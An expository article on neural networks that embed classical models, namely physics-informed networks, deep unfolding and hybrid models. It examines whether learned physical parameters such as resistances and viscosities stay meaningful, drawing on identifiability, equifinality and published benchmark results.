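# Neural networks built around classical models: physics-informed networks, deep unfolding and the meaning of their learned parameters

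## Classical models inside neural networks, and what a meaningful parameter is

Some neural networks contain a classical model, meaning an equation or algorithm that people designed and whose parameters had a stated meaning before any network was trained. The model may be a physical law, a numerical method for solving one, or a procedure that improves an estimate step by step. Training sets some of the model's parameters from data, often together with ordinary network weights. Researchers build such networks in hydrology, climate science, pharmacology, audio engineering and image processing. They often call them interpretable because some of the trained parameters replace quantities in the original model, such as a viscosity or a step size. Whether those parameters keep their original meaning is a separate question from how well the network predicts.

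### Weights, classical parameters and training

An ordinary neural network is a formula made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A single weight has no meaning that can be stated in advance. Even its position is uninformative, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, does not change the function the network computes.

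HBV, a model of river flow from the early 1970s, passes rain and snowmelt through five stores of water. The version in Janssen and Yang's *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) has fifteen parameters. One is the most water the soil can hold. Another is the temperature that separates snow from rain, with an allowed range of −2.5 to 2.5 degrees. A hydrologist who saw a fitted threshold of 9 degrees would know that something had gone wrong, whereas a neural network weight of 9 would not by itself indicate a problem.

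Training works the same way for both kinds of number. A loss function L(θ) measures the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the data, where θ stands for everything trainable. The optimiser computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the slope of the loss in each trainable number, and takes a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − μ∇L(θ)

Here μ is the step size. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient, applies the chain rule backwards through the formula and needs only that each operation have a usable derivative. A classical model can therefore go inside a network, where training updates a resistance in ohms the same way it updates a weight. Training changes the resistance to reduce the loss, even if no real component has the resulting value.

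Computing a circuit's output voltage from its known parts is a forward problem. Working back from recorded voltages to the parts is an inverse problem, which may have many solutions or none. Learning a classical model's parameter from data is also an inverse problem, even if the only goal is a good prediction.

### Where the classical model sits

A classical model can occupy five places, and one small circuit is enough to show most of them. A resistor R followed by a capacitor C to ground makes a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal. With input voltage u and output voltage v, it obeys

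dv/dt = (u − v) / (RC)

In a physics-informed network (PINN), this equation stands in the training loss and not in any layer. An ordinary network takes the time t and returns a voltage v̂(t). Its loss has two parts:

L = mean of (v̂(tᵢ) − vᵢ)² + λ · mean of (v̂′(tⱼ) − (u(tⱼ) − v̂(tⱼ))/τ)²

The first part compares the network's output with the measurements vᵢ. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the network for violating the equation, where τ = RC. For an inverse problem, τ is trainable too. The second part checks the equation only at the chosen times tⱼ, and the *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) count this restriction to finitely many points as a separate source of error.

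The equation can also become a layer. Esqueda, Kuznetsov and Parker (2021), in *Differentiable White-Box Virtual Analog Modeling*, replaced the filter's derivative with a standard numerical approximation, the trapezoidal rule, which gives each voltage sample from the one before it:

vₙ = (ρ(uₙ + uₙ₋₁) + (1 − ρ)vₙ₋₁) / (1 + ρ), with ρ = T/(2RC)

T is the time between samples. This is a differentiable solver: every prediction passes through R and C, and gradients flow back to them.

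When the equation is incomplete, designers can add an unconstrained network g to it, as in dv/dt = (u − v)/(RC) + g(v), and train g and RC together. This is one form of hybrid model. They can also use a network to set the equation's parameters, and the equation then computes the output. Esqueda and colleagues did this for circuits with knobs, where a small network can map a knob's position to the circuit's variable parameters.

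Deep unfolding starts from an algorithm instead of a physical law. Suppose the task is to recover a signal s from observations x by lowering an objective F(s; x). Gradient descent repeats the step

s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = s⁽ᵏ⁾ − μₖ∇F(s⁽ᵏ⁾; x)

until s settles. Unfolding stops after a fixed number of steps, makes each step a layer and trains numbers such as μₖ; applied to ISTA, an algorithm for recovering signals with few nonzero entries, this gives the network LISTA. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, separate two sorts of parameter here. Objective parameters state the problem, for instance a matrix that describes how a lens blurs an image. Hyperparameters such as μₖ only steer the solver. They often make no difference to the answer if the algorithm runs to convergence, but they do when it stops early, which is what an unfolded network does.

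### The claim of interpretability, and three things it can mean

The best-known statement of the claim is in *Algorithm Unrolling* (2021), a survey of unfolding by Monga, Li and Eldar, who call the technique unrolling. They name the "black-box nature" of deep networks as an obstacle to their use, and present unrolling as a promising way to remove this obstacle through a "concrete and systematic connection" between networks and iterative algorithms. In the survey's 2019 preprint, they describe the trained network as a "parameter optimized algorithm" and rate its interpretability as high.

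Later proponents are more careful about calling these networks interpretable. Shlezinger and colleagues reserve "fully interpretable" for networks that learn only the solver's hyperparameters. They say that once the objective parameters are trainable in each layer, the layers' objectives need not be formally related to the original problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) makes the "partial interpretability" of hybrid models depend on identifying the scientific parameters correctly, which is a much stronger condition than having a recognisable formula.

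A learned parameter can be meaningful in three senses:

- It keeps its role if it still occupies its place in the formula. In the filter layer, R still multiplies C.
- It keeps its value if it equals the true quantity, so that a learned R of 12 kilohms means a 12-kilohm resistor.
- It keeps its effect if altering it changes the output as the classical model says. Doubling R should halve the filter's cutoff frequency, 1/(2πRC), above which it increasingly weakens the signal.

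The design fixes a parameter's role, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Either of the other two can fail while the other holds. In the PINN above, training may bring τ to exactly the right value, yet changing τ afterwards changes no prediction, because the voltages come from the network's weights and τ appeared only in the loss. Getting the voltage for another τ means training again, unless the designer made τ an input from the start. In a hybrid model, the parameter can keep its role but lose its effect if the free network fits the data by itself and the output hardly depends on the physical part.

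A classical parameter can be right or wrong only if it describes something outside the algorithm, as a blur matrix describes a real lens. A step size does not, so its value can at most be compared with the one that optimisation theory recommends.

### A filter that hides its parts

In the filter, R and C each have a clear role and effect, but their individual values cannbe determined from recordings of inputs and outputs because the equation contains them only as a product. A 1 kilohm resistor with a 1 microfarad capacitor gives RC = 1 millisecond, and so does a 2 kilohm resistor with a 0.5 microfarad capacitor. Starting from the same voltage, the two circuits produce identical outputs for every input, so no network of any size can distinguish them from such recordings, however long.

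Esqueda and colleagues found this in a real circuit. They built a filter from parts marked 12 kilohms and 68 nanofarads, recorded three minutes of audio through it and trained the solver layer from a deliberately wrong guess of 4.7 kilohms and 47 nanofarads. When they plotted the loss against resistance and capacitance, its minimum was a line instead of a point. Training multiplied both starting values by 1.837, to about 8.6 kilohms and 86 nanofarads. Their product, 0.745 milliseconds, is fairly close to the 0.816 implied by the markings, and the trained filter's frequency response matched the measured one well, but the learned resistance is 28 per cent below the marked one.

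The two scaling factors came out equal because the loss depends only on their product. When both start at 1, their gradients are equal, so they stay equal at every step. The data determined only the product, and how it was split between the factors depended on the starting guess. By the same reasoning, training that started at the marked values would have ended at about 11.5 kilohms and 65 nanofarads, with the same fit. A reader who saw only that run would probably have concluded that the method recovers component values.

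The error does no harm until someone uses the learned resistance for another purpose. If a technician replaces the capacitor with a 100-nanofarad one, for example, the learned resistance gives a predicted time constant of 0.86 milliseconds, while a 12-kilohm resistor gives 1.2 milliseconds.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine a single value for it. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two standard versions of identifiability. Structural identifiability assumes unlimited, noise-free data. If f(t, θ) is the model's output at time t, the model is structurally identifiable at θ* when no other θ gives f(t, θ) = f(t, θ*) for all t. A model may also be identifiable only locally. For example, any small change in the parameters of exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t) changes the output, but swapping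 θ₁ and θ₂ does not.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the available data, which are finite and noisy, determine it with acceptable precision. Preston and colleagues use the example f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Every θ gives a different output, but a sensor with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish θ = 1,000, which gives 1.001, from θ = 2,000, which gives 1.0005.

The Fisher information matrix covers both versions. Let V hold the sensitivities of the output to each parameter, and σ² the variance of the noise; then the matrix is VᵀV/σ². A zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which the parameters can move without any change in the output, and a small one marks a direction that the data barely constrain. For the filter, take the logarithms of R and C as parameters. The output depends only on their sum, so the two columns of V are equal and the matrix is

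a · [1 1; 1 1]

for some positive number a. Its eigenvalues are 2a, for changes that raise R and C together, and 0, for changes that raise one and lower the other by the same factor. The product is therefore well determined and the ratio not at all.

More of the same data would not separate R from C, but recording the current along with the voltages would. The current through the resistor is (u − v)/R, which contains R but not C, so these measurements determine R, and then C. Identifiability therefore depends on both the model and the measurements, and researchers can examine it without training anything. *PBPK-iPINNs* (2025) uses software to test the local structural identifiability of a four-compartment model of a drug in the brain, and estimates the model's parameters with a PINN.

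A classical model that passes such a test by itself may fail once a free network is added, because the learned function can absorb part of the physical component. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) shows that this can happen even in very simple cases. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) reports that the network's own weights are not usually examined.

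### Equifinality

Hydrologists encountered this problem in practice long before they used neural networks. They call it equifinality, meaning that many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. Janssen and Yang review literature from the 1980s and early 1990s in which modellers found that fitting procedures often settled on unrealistic values and that many parameter sets scored about the same. In HBV, for example, the parameter k₀ governs fast surface flow, but only when the water in the upper store rises above a threshold, UZL, which is also fitted. If the fitted UZL is above the highest level the store ever reaches, k₀ has no effect on the output and can take any value.

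Climate models behave similarly. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes a test on a model of a single column of atmosphere, where the true parameters were known. In the best-fitting sets, most parameters stayed far from their true values. Two or three came out right each time, apparently at random.

Repeated training can fail to reveal that the data don't determine a quantity inside the model. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) uses a global model of water and carbon in which networks set the parameters of the physics. The observations include the total water that land returns to the air, but not the share that passes through plants. Ten copies trained from different random starts nearly agreed on that share, with a spread of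 0.031. Another ten were trained with an added term that pushed them apart on plant water use while protecting the fit to the observations. The spread rose to 0.491, about half of the total flux, yet every new copy fitted the test data better than the worst of the original ten. This is one model and one internal quantity, but it shows that agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a value is right.

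A better check, which Preston and colleagues recommend, is to generate artificial data from known parameters and see whether fitting recovers them. This test is easier to pass when the same model is used to generate the data and to fit it. Janssen and Yang needed five runs of their optimiser to find the best HBV parameters on artificial data. On real rivers they needed around a hundred, and still could not be sure they had found the best fit.

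## Physics-informed networks: the equation in the training loss

The low-pass filter's voltage depends only on time. PINNs more often deal with quantities that vary over both space and time and obey a partial differential equation. A common test case is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

u_t + c·u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0

Here u(x, t) is the velocity at position x and time t, and subscripts denote derivatives. The coefficient c sets how strongly the fluid carries its own velocity along, and ν is the viscosity, which smooths out differences in velocity. When ν is small, fast fluid catches up with slow fluid ahead of it and the velocity develops a steep front.

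Researchers in the 1990s were already training neural networks to satisfy differential equations. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis gave the method its name and usual form in two 2017 preprints, followed by the paper *Physics-informed neural networks* (2019).

### Building the loss

An ordinary network takes x and t and returns an estimate û of the velocity. The equation also contains the derivatives û_t, û_x and û_xx. Software computes them by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of backpropagation to the network's inputs instead of its weights. These derivatives of the network's output are exact up to rounding and require no grid.

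A network with one hidden unit is small enough to differentiate by hand. Let û = a·s with s = tanh(wx + bt), where a, w and b are weights. Then

û_t = ab(1 − s²), û_x = aw(1 − s²), û_xx = −2aw²s(1 − s²)

Putting these into the left side of Burgers' equation gives the residual f, the amount by which the network violates the equation at a point:

f = a(1 − s²)·[b + ws(ca + 2νw)]

Setting b = 0 and a = −2νw/c makes f zero everywhere, and this network then describes a stationary front. For larger networks the formula is too long to write out, but the calculation is the same.

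As for the filter, the loss adds a data part and a physics part:

L = mean of (û(xᵢ, tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ · mean of f(xⱼ, tⱼ)²

The first mean is taken over known values of u. The second is taken over collocation points, which need no measurements, so the designer can place thousands of them. In a forward problem, c and ν are fixed, and the known values are the initial and boundary values. In an inverse problem, the known values are measurements, and c and ν are trained along with the weights.

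Both coefficients appear only in f, so the measurements influence them only through the network. The gradient for the viscosity is

∂L/∂ν = −2λ · mean of f·û_xx

and training stops changing ν when this reaches zero. For a given network, the best c and ν are therefore the result of a least-squares regression of û_t on −û·û_x and û_xx, and any error in the network's second derivative passes into the viscosity. The flow must also vary enough. A front that stands still has û_t = 0, so it determines the ratio ν/c but neither coefficient separately, much as the filter's recordings determined only RC.

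### Burgers' equation in 2019

Raissi and colleagues solved the forward problem with c = 1 and ν = 0.01/π, about 0.0032, starting from u = −sin(πx) between x = −1 and x = 1. Their network had eight hidden layers of 20 units, with 3,021 trainable weights and biases in total. They trained it on 100 values of u from the starting state and the edges, and on 10,000 collocation points. Training took about a minute on one graphics card. The relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the solution, was 0.00067.

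For the inverse problem they sampled the exact solution at up to 2,000 random points, which served as both measurements and collocation points, and trained c and ν along with the weights. The percentage errors in the two coefficients were:

| Coefficient and number of measurements | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, 500 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| c, 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
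| ν, 500 | 13.89 | 0.48 | 1.71 | 4.06 |
| ν, 1,000 | 3.72 | 8.26 | 3.48 | 14.54 |
| ν, 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 6.22 | 6.39 |

The estimates of the transport coefficient c were accurate throughout. The viscosity estimates were less reliable, probably because the viscosity term matters only near the front, where û_xx is large. The errors also follow no orderly pattern. With 500 measurements, 1 per cent noise apparently improved the viscosity estimate almost thirtyfold, but it is more likely that single runs vary a lot. In a separate comparison of network sizes, what appears to be the same noise-free set-up with 2,000 measurements has a viscosity error of 1.90 per cent instead of 0.47. A network with two hidden layers of ten units had a viscosity error of 104 per cent. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged the variability and left its cause open.

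### What is readable after training

A user can interpret both the named coefficients and the solution field of a trained PINN. The user can plot or differentiate the field at any point, and it may include quantities that nobody measured. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), which covers inverse problems, Raissi and colleagues trained a network on velocities at 5,000 points in the wake of a cylinder. The network reproduced the pressure pattern without any pressure data, but only up to an added constant, because the flow equations contain the pressure's gradient and not the pressure itself.

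The network's own weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other network. The output stays the same if two tanh units in a layer are swapped along with their weights, or if the signs of a unit's bias and of all weights into and out of it are reversed. For one layer of 20 units, these changes give more than 10²⁴ settings that compute the same function. When Raissi and colleagues write that their approach lets them "open the black-box", they mean that automatic differentiation let them tailor the loss to the equation, which did not give the individual weights a meaning.

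### Unequal loss terms and wrong solutions

The two parts of the loss can differ greatly in scale. Suppose the network's output contains a small error in the form of a ripple, ε·sin(kx). It adds about ε²/2 to the data part, whatever its wavelength, and about (νk²ε)²/2 to the physics part through the viscosity term alone. With the viscosity used in 2019 and λ = 1, a ripple with k = π adds a thousand times less to the physics part than to the data part, while a ripple with a tenth of that wavelength adds ten times more. No single λ balances the two parts at both wavelengths, and training may reduce one part of the loss while leaving the other large.

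Training can also end with a low loss and a wrong solution. A well-documented case is the convection equation, u_t + βu_x = 0, which moves a pattern at speed β without changing its shape. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) started from sin x with periodic boundaries, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). Their PINNs learned it at low speeds, but above β = 10 the relative error approached 100 per cent. An output of zero everywhere has an error of exactly 100 per cent, yet it violates only the starting condition. It satisfies the equation for every β, so a network that had collapsed to zero would provide no information about an unknown β.

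Researchers disagree about the cause. Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the network was large enough to represent the solution, and argued that the physics term makes the loss surface hard to descend. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to rounding. The usual optimiser, L-BFGS, stops when its updates fall below a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, but single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve relative changes smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so training stops too early. When they continued training a failed network in double precision, both the loss and the error fell. At β = 50, double precision cut the error from 0.76 to 0.007.

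This cure depends on the number of collocation points. Xu and colleagues had also solved a wave equation in double precision, with 10,201 points. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, repeated the experiment with 144 points, and it failed. The residual was small at the points and large between them. In the convection case, the network can pass from sin x to zero in the gaps, where the loss does not enforce the equation. Adding a penalty on the slope of the residual made training succeed with the same 144 points. Rounding still matters, since Andersen and Matsubara needed double precision for a stiffer equation. Their result suggests computing the residual at fresh points after training as a quick check.

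### Weights, optimisers and built-in constraints

A common remedy for unequal loss terms is to recompute their weights during training, for instance by raising the weight of a term whose gradient is small. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) tested four such schemes against fixed weights on nine equations. One scheme based on gradient sizes had the lowest median error on five equations, but fixed weights were best on three. Two of the other schemes failed outright on at least one equation.

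Better optimisers have made a larger difference. Adam, the most common choice for neural networks, uses only the slope of the loss. Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS and SSBroyden also estimate its curvature, so they can take long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions. On a Burgers benchmark, *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that SSBroyden was 51 times as accurate as Adam with a ninth of the computation. Von Bargen's group trained first with another optimiser, SOAP, and then with SSBroyden in double precision. Their median error on Burgers' equation was about 9 × 10⁻⁸ after three minutes, thousands of times smaller than the 2019 figure. Double precision without the quasi-Newton stage brought no measurable gain.

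The drawback of SSBroyden is that it needs a lot of memory, because it stores one number for every pair of trainable parameters. That is about nine million numbers for the 2019 network and a trillion for a network with a million parameters. *SS-ESOAP* (2026) reports that a similar method ran out of memory before the layers reached 600 units.

Designers can also remove terms from the loss by building conditions into the formula. For the Burgers problem above, let N(x, t) be the network and set

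û = −sin(πx) + t(1 − x²)·N(x, t)

Whatever the network's weights, this gives the starting state at t = 0 and zero at x = ±1, so only the residual remains in the loss. For complicated shapes, a function that grows with distance from the boundary replaces 1 − x². *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks* (2025) combines such functions with adaptive weights.

Raissi and colleagues used a similar construction for the cylinder wake, where conservation of mass requires u_x + v_y = 0 for the two velocity components u and v. Their network has two outputs, the pressure and a function ψ, and they compute the velocities from ψ as u = ψ_y and v = −ψ_x. Then u_x + v_y equals ψ_yx − ψ_xy, which is always zero. Most full equations of motion cannot be built into the network's outputs this way, so they stay in the loss as a penalty and the trained network satisfies them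 only approximately.

### Comparison with standard solvers on forward problems

When the coefficients are known, the alternative to a PINN is a conventional numerical solver, which is usually much faster. *Benchmarking Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Boundary Element Method* (Rincón-Cardeño, Pérez-Bernal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on sound waves scattering off a cylinder, with both at an error of about 7 per cent. The PINN took 290 seconds in total, and the boundary element method, which solves for unknowns only on the obstacle's surface, took 2.1 seconds. Outside the region used for training, the PINN's error grew to about seven times the size of the solution, while the solver's error stayed at 7 per cent. The PINN followed the original 2019 formulation with equal loss weights, so current methods would probably do better, but they would need to be about 140 times faster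 to match the solver.

Other recent comparisons mostly agree. For elastic waves, *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports 20.5 seconds for a finite-difference solution and 4.5 to 11 hours for PINN training. *Beyond PINNs* (2026) uses a curvature-based training method and still finds finite element solvers considerably faster.

*Deep-Learning Solvers and Surrogates for Infinity and p-Laplace Problems* (2026) describes one exception, a nonlinear equation on which a PINN trained in 1,453 seconds, compared with 2,776 for a finite element solver, and had an error more than a hundred times smaller. The test used only one finite element resolution and a problem with a smooth solution, which probably favoured the network. Weak baselines are common in this field. Rincón-Cardeño and colleagues cite a review of fluid mechanics in which 79 per cent of the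 machine-learning solvers that were claimed to beat standard methods had not been adequately compared with them.

A PINN can take less total time than a conventional solver, even including training, when users need many solutions of the same equation. The designer makes the problem's parameters inputs to the network, so that one training run covers a range of their values. *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026) does this for an elastic material. Training the single-layer model took 6.2 minutes, after which each evaluation took 0.0025 seconds, against 0.47 for a finite element solution, so the network saves time overall after about 800 evaluations. Because the parameters are inputs, changing one still changes the solution after training.

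*Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a review, concludes that classical solvers remain superior for routine forward simulation and that PINNs are strongest when they combine equations with measurements, as inverse problems require. Raissi has since co-written *NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026), a method that relies on a conventional solver for the physics. It trains a network until its output agrees with the state that the solver computes from that output. The paper presents this as a way around the training failures of standard PINNs and their sensitivity to loss weights.

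## How well physics-informed networks recover physical constants

A PINN estimates a coefficient from its own fitted curve, so errors in the curve cause errors in the coefficient. Under fairly general conditions, they bias the estimate towards zero.

### Why a soft penalty biases the estimate

Exponential decay, du/dt = −ku, is simple enough to work through. Let û be the network's fitted curve on the interval from 0 to T. The physics loss ∫(û′ + kû)² dt is quadratic in k and smallest at

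k̂ = −∫ûû′ dt / ∫û² dt

As with the viscosity in Burgers' equation, training stops changing the coefficient at this point if the collocation points are dense enough to approximate the integrals.

Now write û = u + e, where u is the true solution and e the leftover fitting error. Because u′ = −ku, the two integrals become

−∫ûû′ dt = k∫u² dt − [ue + e²/2], with the bracket evaluated between 0 and T

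∫û² dt = ∫u² dt + 2∫ue dt + ∫e² dt

Suppose the error is negligible at both ends of the interval and uncorrelated with the signal. Then the bracket and the cross term 2∫ue dt drop out, leaving

k̂ = k / (1 + r), with r = ∫e² dt / ∫u² dt

If the error in the curve has 10 per cent of the signal's energy, the estimated decay rate is about 9 per cent too low, because wiggles add to the curve's energy but not to its net fall from start to finish. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it affects any regression on a noisy variable.

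An error with 10 per cent of the signal's energy has nearly a third of its amplitude, so the fit is poor. An error with a tenth of the signal's amplitude biases k̂ by only 1 per cent. The bias also depends on the assumption about the ends. If u starts at 1 and decays almost to zero, a brief 5 per cent overshoot at the start raises k̂ by about 10 per cent, so the bias can be positive or negative.

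Viscosity is more vulnerable because it multiplies a second derivative. In the heat equation u_t = νu_xx, r is the ratio of the energy in the error's second derivative to that in the signal's. A steady ripple with 1 per cent of the signal's amplitude and a tenth of its wavelength gives r = 1, which would halve the estimated viscosity. The physics loss penalises such ripples heavily, so training suppresses most of them, but fitting noisy measurements tends to reintroduce them.

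### Viscosity recovery against a finite element baseline

Jekic, Natsaridou and colleagues (2025) tested the common claim that PINNs are well suited to noisy inverse problems in *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems*. In their baseline, a standard optimiser adjusts the viscosity to reduce the mismatch between the measurements and the flow computed by a finite element solver. To separate errors in the PINN's viscosity estimate from errors in its flow field, they also used the solver to compute the flow from the PINN's estimate. They ran each method 30 times at each noise level.

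One test used the two-dimensional Taylor–Green vortex, a pattern of whirls whose velocity decays as e^(−2νt), where ν is the viscosity. The true viscosity was 0.1, and about 99,000 velocity measurements carried Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Velocities never exceed 1, so σ = 1 is an extreme noise level.

| σ | Velocity error, PINN | Velocity error, PINN viscosity in solver | Velocity error, baseline | Mean viscosity bias, PINN | Mean viscosity bias, baseline |
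|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | −2.1% | +0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0005 | −5.3% | +0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0093 | 0.0009 | −8.8% | +0.1% |
| 1 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0013 | −9.8% | +0.1% |

The velocity errors are root-mean-square values. At σ = 1, the baseline's error was 0.0013, compared with about 0.01 for the better of the two PINN procedures.

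The PINN's viscosity was significantly too low from σ = 0.05 upwards. Attenuation could explain this, since the viscosity here is half a decay rate. At σ = 1 the network's velocity error is about 4 per cent of the typical velocity. If most of that error were ripples a third as long as the vortices, attenuation alone would lower the viscosity by roughly 10 per cent. Jekic and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest that once the physics loss is small, the optimiser can reduce it further by lowering the viscosity, which makes the equation wrong and leaves training stuck in a worse solution. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model improves its training score without achieving the training's purpose.

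At high noise, the network failed in a different way. Jekic and colleagues needed an adaptive scheme to rebalance the two parts of the loss, and with noisy data the scheme seems to have given the data so much weight that the network fitted the noise and the physics loss grew by orders of magnitude. The viscosity estimate often stayed near the true value for a while before this happened. The validation loss did not reliably show when to stop training, because it was also computed on noisy measurements.

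The Burgers test used the 2019 problem with 2,560 measurements. Without noise, the PINN's mean estimate of the viscosity was 3 per cent too low and the baseline's was 4 per cent too high. At σ = 1, the PINN's median estimate was 45 per cent too low and the baseline's was 10 per cent too low. At σ = 10 and above, some PINN runs returned viscosities more than a thousand times too large. Even so, solving the equation with the PINN's viscosity gave predictions about as good as the baseline's at nearly every noise level, so much of the PINN's prediction error came from its learned field rather than its viscosity estimate. Adding the transport coefficient as a second unknown made the viscosity estimates worse. At σ = 1, the PINN's median was 80 per cent too low and the baseline's was 26 per cent too high.

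PINNs compared most favourably with the baseline on computing time and memory in the three-dimensional vortex. The baseline took 19.9 hours on average and used almost 2 gigabytes of memory on each of 55 processor cores. The PINN took 10.8 hours and used 1.1 gigabytes in total, hardly more than in two dimensions. About 20 per cent of the baseline's runs failed outright, compared with under 1 per cent of the PINN's. But more than a quarter of the PINN's runs ended at the lowest viscosity the set-up allowed, 69 per cent below the truth, and Jekic and colleagues did not count these as failures. The baseline's failures were easy to spot, and the mean of its remaining runs was within 4 per cent of the truth at every noise level. The PINN's estimates showed no consistent bias in this test but varied widely.

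PINNs scaled better in memory and running time but not in accuracy. The time advantage is uncertain, because much of the baseline's running time went into evaluating the flow at every measurement point, and fewer points might have been enough.

### Accurate fields with wrong coefficients

A user who has no independent value for the coefficient will probably judge a PINN by its predictions. Penuela and Ouerdane (2025), in *The curse of dimensionality*, used low-pass filters to show how misleading this can be. They simulated noise-free voltages for a filter with one resistor and one capacitor, and for a chain of two such stages. The two-stage circuit's output depends on its four component values only through R₁C₁R₂C₂ and R₂C₂ + R₁(C₁ + C₂), so infinitely many sets of components produce the same output. Penuela and Ouerdane therefore scored the poles, which set the circuit's decay rates and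 which the output does determine. The one-stage filter has a single pole at −1/(RC).

They searched over thousands of configurations and reported the networks that extrapolated best and those that recovered the poles most accurately. For the one-stage filter, the network that extrapolated best explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the voltage, but its pole was wrong by 99.7 per cent. The network with the most accurate pole was within 0.17 per cent and predicted slightly less well. For the two-stage filter, the best predictor had pole errors of 82 and 93 per cent, while the network with the most accurate poles, off by 3 and 5 per cent, explained only about half of the variance. Selecting by pole error requires knowing the true poles, so a user who doesn't know them can select only by prediction.

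The loss weights are a likelier cause of the one-stage result than the ill-posed inverse problem, which Penuela and Ouerdane blame. Ill-posedness cannot explain that result, because the recordings do determine RC. In the network that extrapolated best, the physics loss had a weight of about two millionths, so the equation had almost no influence on the fit. Searching for the best predictions can evidently favour settings that make the physics loss negligible. Supplying the true value of R₂ gave a network with accurate predictions and pole errors of 4 and 7 per cent, although it too was selected by its pole error.

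Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Beyond Field Accuracy*, measured how closely a network's error in predicting the field is related to its error in estimating the coefficient. They estimated the viscosity in Burgers' equation, a reaction coefficient in the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of two phases, and a mobility ratio in the Buckley–Leverett equation, which describes water displacing oil in rock. Each data set had 200 measurements, with noise equal to 30 per cent of the field's standard deviation. Across 24 trained networks, the correlation between the two errors was 0.057.

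Their diagnosis generalises the decay calculation. Freeze the trained network and insert the true coefficient p into the equation. Let f₀ be the list of residuals at the collocation points, and J the rate at which they change with log p. To first order, the shift in log p that makes the residuals smallest is

D = −(J·f₀) / (J·J)

For exponential decay under the earlier assumptions, D = −r/(1 + r). With r = 0.1, the predicted estimate is 8.7 per cent too low, close to the exact error of 9.1 per cent.

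The formula shows why a small residual does not guarantee an accurate coefficient. A small residual aligned with J shifts the coefficient more than a much larger one orthogonal to J, which has no effect. In 24 frozen networks, the size of the shift predicted by D had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual shift of the minimum, compared with 0.53 for field error and 0.14 for the mean squared residual. D also correctly predicted the direction of the final coefficient error in 237 of 240 newly trained networks. Computing D requires the true coefficient, so D can explain errors in synthetic tests but cannot correct an estimate from real data.

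Zhang and Tao also fitted the same 240 data sets with a conventional solver, to see how much of the error came from the data. The average coefficient errors were:

| Equation | PINN | Conventional fit |
|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Buckley–Leverett | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Burgers | 13.8% | 17.3% |

For the Allen–Cahn equation, the PINN caused most of the error, and better training could reduce it. For the Burgers equation, the measurements were the main limit on accuracy, and the PINN beat the conventional fit even though that fit's solver used the same grid that had generated the data. A biased estimator can be more accurate if its estimates vary less.

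Building the initial and boundary conditions into the network did not reliably help. It cut the error on the Burgers equation from 16.6 to 5.5 per cent with one training scheme, but it widened the gap to the conventional fit by 28 per cent on average across all the tests.

### Low loss and a wrong constant

A low loss also doesn't show that the constants in the equation are correct. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) deliberately trained networks with wrong constants, which they call parameter poisoning, although a typing error would have the same effect. In one test, they modelled flow in a box with a sliding lid, where the Reynolds number, which measures inertia relative to viscosity, should have been 400. When they put 800 in the loss instead, training ended at a loss of 0.0071, slightly below the 0.0088 reached with the correct value,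 but the solution differed from the correctly trained one by 71 per cent. Burgers' equation was much less sensitive, and tripling its viscosity changed the solution by 8 per cent.

Some of the differences in the box flow must come from unstable training. The correct Reynolds number was 100, but a network trained with Re = 90 differed from the reference by 62.5 per cent, while one trained with Re = 50 differed by only 13.4 per cent. These were single runs, and the physics cannot explain why the value closer to 100 gave the larger difference. The main finding does not depend on the exact percentages, since the loss only measures agreement with whatever equation the user supplies.

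McShannon and Dietrich tried six ways of detecting that a network had been trained with a different coefficient from the one on its label, and none was reliable in every case. A seventh worked on all three of their equations. They computed the trained network's residual at 31 values of the Reynolds number, without retraining, and looked for the minimum, which fell near the value used in training. It lay between 145 and 155 for networks trained with 150 but labelled 100, and between 100 and 105 for correct networks.

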